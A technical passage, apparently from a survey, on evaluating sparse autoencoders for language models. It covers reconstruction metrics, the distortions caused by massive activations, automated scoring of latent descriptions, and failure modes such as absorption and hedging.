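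Many papers report loss recovered instead. This requires another run in which zeros replace the activations:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts no better than if the activations were replaced with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes this score on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each that were not in the training data.

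The weakness of this score is that its baseline, setting the residual stream to zero, damages a model so much that even a bad reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose that the original loss is 3.0, zeros raise it to 13.0 and reconstructions raise it to 3.2. Loss recovered is then 98%, although perplexity has risen from 20 to about 25. At an MLP layer where zeros raise the loss only to 3.5, the same 0.2 increase from reconstructions would give a score of 60%. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their largest GPT-4 autoencoder, even though its reconstructions reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

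### Reading the sparsity-fidelity curve

These scores mean little without L0. Principal component analysis reconstructs every activation perfectly if it keeps all its components, but its L0 is then about equal to the number of dimensions. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders of each design at different sparsity levels and plot accuracy against L0. One design beats another if it is more accurate at every L0.

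On such a plot, allowing more active latents moves a dictionary along its curve, while widening the dictionary lowers the whole curve. Four published Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B illustrate this. With about 16,000 latents, the FVU was 24.5% at an L0 of 42 and 20.6% at an L0 of 82. With about 64,000 latents, it was 21.3% at an L0 of 38 and 17.7% at an L0 of 74. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many other scores also change with sparsity.

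The shape of the curve can depend on the measure of accuracy. When He and colleagues doubled L0 from 80 to 160 in Qwen3-1.7B, explained variance hardly changed but the model's predictions generally improved. Explained variance also stayed high in layers 2 to 4, despite the damage reconstructions do there. FVU doesn't measure how much the later layers depend on each direction.

Reconstruction errors might also be unusually harmful for their size. Wes Gurnee found that they raised a model's loss more than random changes of equal length to its activations, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts. In later studies, the gap disappeared when researchers instead compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activations.

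### Massive activations and hidden error

FVU can be misleading when a single direction contains nearly all the variance. In many language models, early MLP layers produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, such as the first token in GPT-2.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured the consequences in the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average:

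FVU_total = w · FVU_first + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, and it accounted for less than 0.3% of their total error. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

FVU_rest ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

For example, let w be 0.99 and the total FVU 0.2%. Out of 100 units of variance, 99 lie along the dominant direction and 1 lies outside it. The error is 0.2 units, nearly all of it outside the dominant direction, so the autoencoder misses about 20% of the variance there even though its explained variance is 99.8%. In the models that Delisle and Tan measured, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows some of their results for TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents.

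| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen dictionary has by far the best total FVU of the six, explaining 99.96% of the variance. But it explains the smallest share of the variance outside the dominant direction, and it has the highest splice cost, at 0.115. A similar imbalance may account for some striking scores for image models. For example, one dictionary explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its latents in use.

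The problem mostly affects comparisons between models or layers. Two dictionaries for the same activations share the same w, so total FVU still ranks them correctly if both reconstruct the dominant direction well. Whitening breaks this condition. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but made total FVU 2.4 times as high.

Total FVU understates the error outside the dominant direction by different amounts in different published dictionaries. The FVU outside that direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times the total. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, as the developers had done in training, the two figures nearly agreed at the early and middle layers. Excluding only the first token greatly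 reduces the dominant direction's share in some models but not others. The share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Unstable latents at the top of the ranking

Massive activations also distort judgements about which latents matter. Researchers often rank latents by importance, meaning how much the model's loss rises when they set one latent to zero in the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, and counted a latent as matched if some decoder direction in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In five of the ten models, the most important latents were less likely to have a match than latents chosen at random. About 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

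The cause is that there are many equally good ways to build one direction out of several. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the dictionary contains

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u,  d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation 100v by giving both latents a value of 100, because the two u components cancel. Any other choice of u works just as well, so each run can learn a different one. If a researcher then sets the second latent to zero, the reconstruction becomes 50v + 87u. The 87u component was never in the activation, and the model's loss rises sharply. Much of that rise comes from the broken cancellation, which makes the latent look more important than it is. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside v reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss.

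The sparsity rule determines whether this happens. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it does not penalise the pair above as long as the pair fits within that limit. An L1 penalty adds up the strengths, which come to 200 for the pair and 100 for a single latent pointing along v, so it favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

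Ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty matched 95% to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested. TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU did much worse wherever the dominant direction held at least 93% of the variance, and Gated autoencoders ranged from 11% to 99%. The L1 penalty, which researchers abandoned because of shrinkage, therefore has an advantage that does not appear in comparisons of reconstruction error.

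### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a fix that doesn't change the sparsity rule. They subtract the mean and the component along the dominant direction from each activation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add both back to its output. The model still receives the massive activations it needs, but the latents no longer have to represent them. The table shows the effect.

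| Model | Top 50 latents matched, before | After | Reduction in FVU outside the direction | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The accuracy gains probably come from freeing latents that would otherwise help represent the dominant direction. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partly aligned with that direction. The new method stores one extra number per token, the size of the removed component. When it used one fewer latent to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement in FVU on Qwen and 68% to 80% on three other models.

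Users of an existing dictionary can get most of the improvement in the ranking without retraining, by excluding latents whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of live latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then have a match. These latents are also more useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents from the top 50. Latents from the original ranking never switched the preference, while those from the filtered ranking did so in 32% of cases and those from the retrained autoencoder in 37.5%. On Gemma 2 2B, where one direction dominates less, all three sets of latents worked about 64% of the time.

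The fix does not make the whole dictionary stable. Between 44% and 68% of all latents had a match, with or without it. The fix also helps little where no single direction dominates the variance. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents had a match without the fix.

### The structure of the remaining error

Even with the dominant direction set aside, a good dictionary leaves much of the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues call this remainder dark matter and asked whether it is just noise. For each of 329 published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map from the activations to their reconstruction errors. On held-out activations, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70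 and 0.95.

To explain this, they divide the error into three parts:

error = features missing from the dictionary + dense component + mistakes introduced by the autoencoder

A missing feature is still a direction in the activation, so a linear map can largely recover it. The dense component is anything that a few directions cannot describe, such as noise. The autoencoder's own mistakes come from a non-linear encoder, so a linear map should reproduce them less accurately. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the predictable error consists mainly of missing features and the dense component, and that the unpredictable error consists mainly of mistakes the autoencoder introduces.

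If so, a wider dictionary should reduce only the predictable error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable error did stay roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. The unpredictable error would then form part of the floor that Gao and colleagues found in their scaling formula. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

New autoencoders trained on the predictable error left 54% of its variance unexplained. Those trained on the unpredictable error left 59% unexplained, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Replacing the encoder with a search for better latent values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of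 the unpredictable error.

The three-part explanation is less well supported than the measurements. It worked on artificial activations made from an autoencoder's own reconstructions, where the estimated dense component and introduced errors closely followed the amounts of noise the researchers had added, but it failed on sums of random directions.

### SAEBench and practical measures

Karvonen and colleagues tested how well accurate reconstruction predicts usefulness by training over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scoring them on eight measures. The autoencoders had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

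| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent stays silent when a more specific one is active |
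| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but preserves other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for gender stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept |

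Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (a ReLU design with a modified sparsity penalty) and ordinary ReLU. The order was different on other measures. Matryoshka ranked fifth on loss recovered but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Gated beat p-anneal on loss recovered but had more absorption. ReLU ranked last on loss recovered, but its dictionaries with an L0 above 200 gave the best results when a probe could use only one latent.

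Dictionary width also had mixed effects. Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but for most designs they also had more absorption and were worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that these problems arise because general latents split, so no small group of latents captures a whole concept. They conclude that good accuracy at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary.

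The practical measures cover only concepts that have labelled data. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts involved poorly. Some scores are also noisy, a problem that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines. The best L0 varied by task, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary and a dictionary that suits one use may not suit another.

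## Finding out what a latent means

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of latents with unknown meanings. To name a latent, a researcher collects inputs that activate it, describes what they have in common, and tests whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this description as a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour. Some dictionaries have millions of latents, so language models now do most of the describing and testing.

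### Collecting inputs and writing a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for describing latents. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. Passages this short are unlikely to show what a latent means if it tracks something over a longer text. Rare latents are also a problem, since about 30% of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens.

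Many researchers interpret a latent using only the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each of 36,864 latents from its top 16 passages, and built a map for browsing the results. Descriptions also let users search a dictionary by text query.

The strongest examples are usually the clearest, but they can make a description too narrow. Given the top passages for one latent, the model described it as representing a buffer that separates or protects things. Given passages from the whole range of activation, it added words such as "buff" and "Buffy". Paulo and colleagues found that the broader description was right for 93% of test passages, and the narrower one for 74%. For a latent about food and leftovers, the description from the top passages was right 89% of the time,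 while the full range produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that was right only 54% of the time. On average, sampling from the whole range worked slightly better.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, which Cunningham and colleagues later used on latents. The score measures how well the activations predicted from a description, token by token, correlate with the real ones. The project used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

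Simulation can reward descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, illustrated this in a July 2024 post with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall, meaning it covers most of the real activations, but low precision, because it also predicts many that do not occur. The description "stop after don't" is precise but has low recall because it misses "stop" after "won't". A simulator given the broad description could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

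In detection and fuzzing, the scoring model instead answers yes-or-no questions, which makes these methods much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time.

| Method | What the scoring model has to decide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the latent is on each token | Descriptions that are too broad |
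| Detection | Whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | Which token activates it |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | Which contexts it requires |

The scores for a single description can differ sharply. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right kind of word but not the right contexts. A description of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the model to predict the exact part of the address. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

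The results also depend on the test passages. A description written from the strongest examples usually does worse on weaker ones. For this reason, descriptions in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. Random inactive passages make the test too easy, because most of them do not contain the word "stop" and so cannot show whether the latent activates only when "don't" comes before it.

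A harder test of a description is whether it distinguishes a latent from similar ones. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. Those 101 latents came from two models and many layers, so some may represent the same concept at different points, but they can't be distinguished by the label alone. McCann proposes asking a language model to use a latent's description to distinguish texts that activate only that latent from texts that activate only a similar one. A description that fits both equally well would score about 0.5.

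*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a version of this test in which the passages that don't activate the latent do activate another one with a similar decoder direction. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and has two language models score each other's work.

The way software builds a test can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In correctly marked examples, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In false examples, it sets the number of marks to the average number of tokens with any activation in correct examples. False examples therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

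A rule using only the number of marks, and not the description or the text, reached 96.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and false examples). The language models that had done the scoring reached 83.8%. The rule requires the number of marks in the false examples, but a version that infers this number from the marks in the test still reached 90.5%.

The language models did not appear to use this shortcut, and Chen does not show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. But a high score alone is weak evidence for a description, especially since latents trained on a randomly initialised model can score about as well as those trained on a real one. A useful check is to repeat the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at an average of 0.33 with the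 right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose that a concept makes up 0.1% of tokens, and that a latent is active on 90% of the concept's tokens and 1% of all others. In a million tokens, the counts are:

| | Tokens | Tokens on which the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 activations, or about 8%, are on the concept.

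The strongest examples may hide this completely. If the concept's tokens activate the latent more strongly than any others, they fill the top 8% of its activations, and the 40 strongest examples will all show the concept. A random sample of 40 activations would include about three on the concept's tokens. A test with equal numbers of concept tokens and other tokens also hides the problem, because the latent separates the two groups with 94.5% accuracy and 99% of its activations are on concept tokens.

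For a rare concept, even a small rate of false activations can be too high. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent has a low enough rate. Arabic script is about as rare as the concept above, and 81% of the latent's activations are on it, so the latent can be active on at most 0.03% of other tokens. Ignoring weak activations can also help. If a higher cut-off removed 99% of the false activations in the example above and a third of the true ones, about 86% of the remaining activations would be correct.

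### Reading a latent by its effects

A description of a latent's inputs may not explain what the latent does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions. It also found little to no evidence that the neurons causally affected how the model used the concepts described.

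The simplest way to study a latent's effects is to multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits. The result shows which next tokens the latent directly makes more likely. In one example from EleutherAI, a latent in a Pythia model was active on punctuation and words such as prepositions, with no obvious pattern, but the tokens it promoted most included "her", "she" and "herself".

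Paulo and colleagues test descriptions of such effects with intervention scoring. They add the latent's decoder direction while the model generates text, then measure how much the altered text, compared with normal text, raises the probability that another language model assigns to the description. They compare interventions that change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make any output predictable. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a latent that seems uninterpretable from its inputs may still have a clear effect on the output.

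*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) interprets latents from the model's weights alone. Its method compares each encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to find the words that activate the latent, and each decoder direction with the unembedding matrix to find the words the latent promotes. A latent counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

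By this definition, about a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were semantic on the output side. This share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers mostly recognised input tokens, while those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens. When Liu and Deng removed semantic latents, the logit of the top associated token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic latents of similar size.

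Some latents instead affect which tokens the model draws information from, a role that a description of topics or words would miss. Liu and Deng calculated how each decoder direction interacts with the next layer's attention heads, and identified latents that strongly affect what a token attends to or how much attention it receives. Removing latents that affect what a token attends to typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing matched controls.

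*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separates latents for stored information, such as a city's country, from latents for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The researchers studied three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To find latents for operations, they looked for those active on at least 90% of a task's examples across many different prompts. They found between 4 and 78 for each task in each dictionary, and none of these were among the latents selected for city-country facts.

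These latents had a large effect on the model's answers. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which random words. Removing nine latents reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The researchers then removed latents one at a time, each in up to 64 contexts, and compared the changes in the logits. If a latent always promoted the same tokens, these changes would point in one direction. They did so in only 3 of 239 cases for latents selected on the prompt-based tasks, and for 25 of the 10,632 country latents with enough data. This makes sense for copying, since the right output changes with the prompt. The country latents more often had effects confined to a few directions, in 14% to 36% of cases depending on the dictionary. The method could not classify the effects of many other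 latents.

A list of promoted tokens only partly describes a latent, because later layers can change the latent's effect from one context to another. Liu and Deng removed each latent only on the prompt that activated it most, so their tests do not contradict this.

### Describing latents in image models

To interpret a latent in an image model, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most, with the active patches highlighted. A vision-language model can then describe the pattern, as in Shabalin and colleagues' study of FLUX.1. But one patch has many properties, so a latent that is active on a bird's striped wing could represent the stripes, their spacing or their colour.

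Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing the latent and turning the result back into an image. They worked with DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which encode images but do not generate them, so they added a separate image decoder. If a latent has value z and decoder direction w, the edited activation is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and setting it above 1 strengthens it.

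To compare kinds of evidence, the researchers chose 1,000 latents. For each latent, they chose five pairs of similar images in which one image activated the latent much more than the other. GPT-5.6 Terra had to identify the image that activated the latent more, which it would do 50% of the time by guessing. The table shows its accuracy for DINOv3 on photographs of birds, cars and general objects.

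| Evidence about the latent | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The written descriptions lost information that was in the images, even though the same model had written them. Adding edited images raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lowered it slightly on ImageNet. Adding weakly activating images helped more. Seeing what a latent does in a diffusion model requires no extra decoder, because the model itself generates the edited image.

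### Are latents less polysemantic than neurons?

Latents get higher automated scores than neurons. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 latents and 0.62 for neurons, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Random descriptions scored 0.51. The gap was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where latents scored 0.81 and neurons 0.55.

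In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used labelled data instead of descriptions. They compared Gemma 2 2B's own activations with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation and counted how many appeared on every concept's list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the base model and 18% in the smaller dictionary, which means that many latents still responded strongly to all four.

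This count treats a unit as shared even if it responds to each concept at a clearly different strength. The researchers therefore also measured how well each unit's activation distributions f₁, …, f_k separate k concepts:

D = √([H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k)

Here M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows the average D over all units.

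| Dataset | Base model | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The improvement is consistent, but the comparison favours the latents. The base model's "neurons" are coordinates of its hidden state, not MLP neurons, and the axes of that state are largely arbitrary. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, which is more likely for a unit that is rarely active. A latent that separates sports from business news could still respond to several unrelated things within sports.

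An average over all latents also gives a rare latent as much weight as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the heavily used latents matter more, since they appear in more explanations of the model's behaviour. They set out five criteria for a good dictionary:

- Each concept has only one latent (non-redundancy).
- The latents cover all the concepts (completeness).
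- Each latent represents one concept (monosemanticity).
- No latents are dead.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

To find the heavily used latents, they calculate each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), samples latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking. A language model reads a latent's description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and must rank the passages by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Every question covers the full range of activation, whereas a random sample of text might never activate a rare latent.

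Zhang and Wang applied the test to over 600 autoencoders and more than 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap was about six points for BatchTopK and five for TopK, but there was no significant gap for Gated or JumpReLU. The dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. The difference is small, but it persisted when they matched latents by how often they were active and, in a smaller check, when they changed the language models.

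The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either one's decoder direction to the model's activations on other text raised the logit of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount. Descriptions based only on the inputs that activate them would make these two latents look unrelated.

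Dominance measures how active a latent is, and a very active latent may not have a large effect on the model's output. Still, the results are a reason to check the most active latents individually before relying on a dictionary's average score.

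## How learned latents fail to match single concepts

A latent with a convincing description can still be the wrong unit. It may respond to only part of a concept, combine several, or have no counterpart in a retrained dictionary. The loss function causes some of these failures, and features that do not lie along a single direction may cause others.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting means that one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

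Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the problem using the first letters of words, which are easy to label. One Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". To count such splits, the researchers trained probes (simple classifiers) that could use only k latents, and increased k one at a time. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common at low L0. Splits do little harm if a user can find all the parts, which together still cover the concept.

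Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" supplied the letter information instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the letter direction. Setting this latent to zero impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the letter direction from the latent.

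As in the earlier example of commas and punctuation, the sparsity term rewards the arrangement that saves an active latent:

| Word | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sugar" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short", whose direction now includes "starts with S" |

Chanin and colleagues also prove that even a little absorption pays. Let f₁ be the direction of a general feature and f₂ that of a specific one that never occurs without it, with the two directions perpendicular. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the share of f₁ that the specific latent has taken over. When both features are present, the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

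(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is correct for every δ. But the average sum of the latents' values, which the L1 penalty measures, is

p_both(2 − δ) + p_general only

and it falls as δ rises. If the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. If decoder directions must have length 1, the specific latent needs a value of 1.41 instead of 1, and the sum is 0.27, which is still a saving.

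In artificial data with four perpendicular features, a trained autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one). Absorption still occurred, but only partially, when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

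Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their absorption rate is the share of words, among those whose first letter a probe identifies correctly, on which all the main latents for that letter are inactive and another latent clearly supplies the letter information. The measure misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents together supply that information, so the true rates are probably higher than reported ones, such as the 0.49 for BatchTopK in the Matryoshka comparison. But first letters may be an unusually bad case, since every common word can have its own latent that absorbs the letter.

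Training does not always produce absorption, even when absorption would lower the loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, where some features occurred only alongside others. No run recovered the whole dictionary, and no latent met the study's definition of a merger of two features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and the latents were active at least ten times as often as the features. These were plain ReLU autoencoders with no method for reviving dead latents, and the data contained far more overlap than the four-feature test. Absorption may therefore be typical of autoencoders that otherwise work well, and harder data may produce a more general failure.

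### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for every feature, a latent for one feature also includes parts of other features correlated with it.

If there is only one latent for the same two features and its direction is f₁, the error is 1 whenever f₂ is present, or 0.050 on average. The direction with the lowest error is roughly f₁ + 0.24f₂, rescaled to length 1, and its average error is 0.038. The latent that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data had almost exactly this mixture. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the mixed latent is active no more often than the correct one. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other instead. Too low an L0 causes mixing for a similar reason, because too few latents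 can be active at once even if there are enough in total.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the latent | Encoder and decoder change differently | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

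To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. The old directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents but persisted at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took the most from an existing latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which pages often use to link to their style sheets.

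### Matryoshka weights and orthogonality terms

Widening a dictionary increases absorption and narrowing it increases hedging, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption, but their smaller nested levels act as narrow dictionaries and show more hedging.

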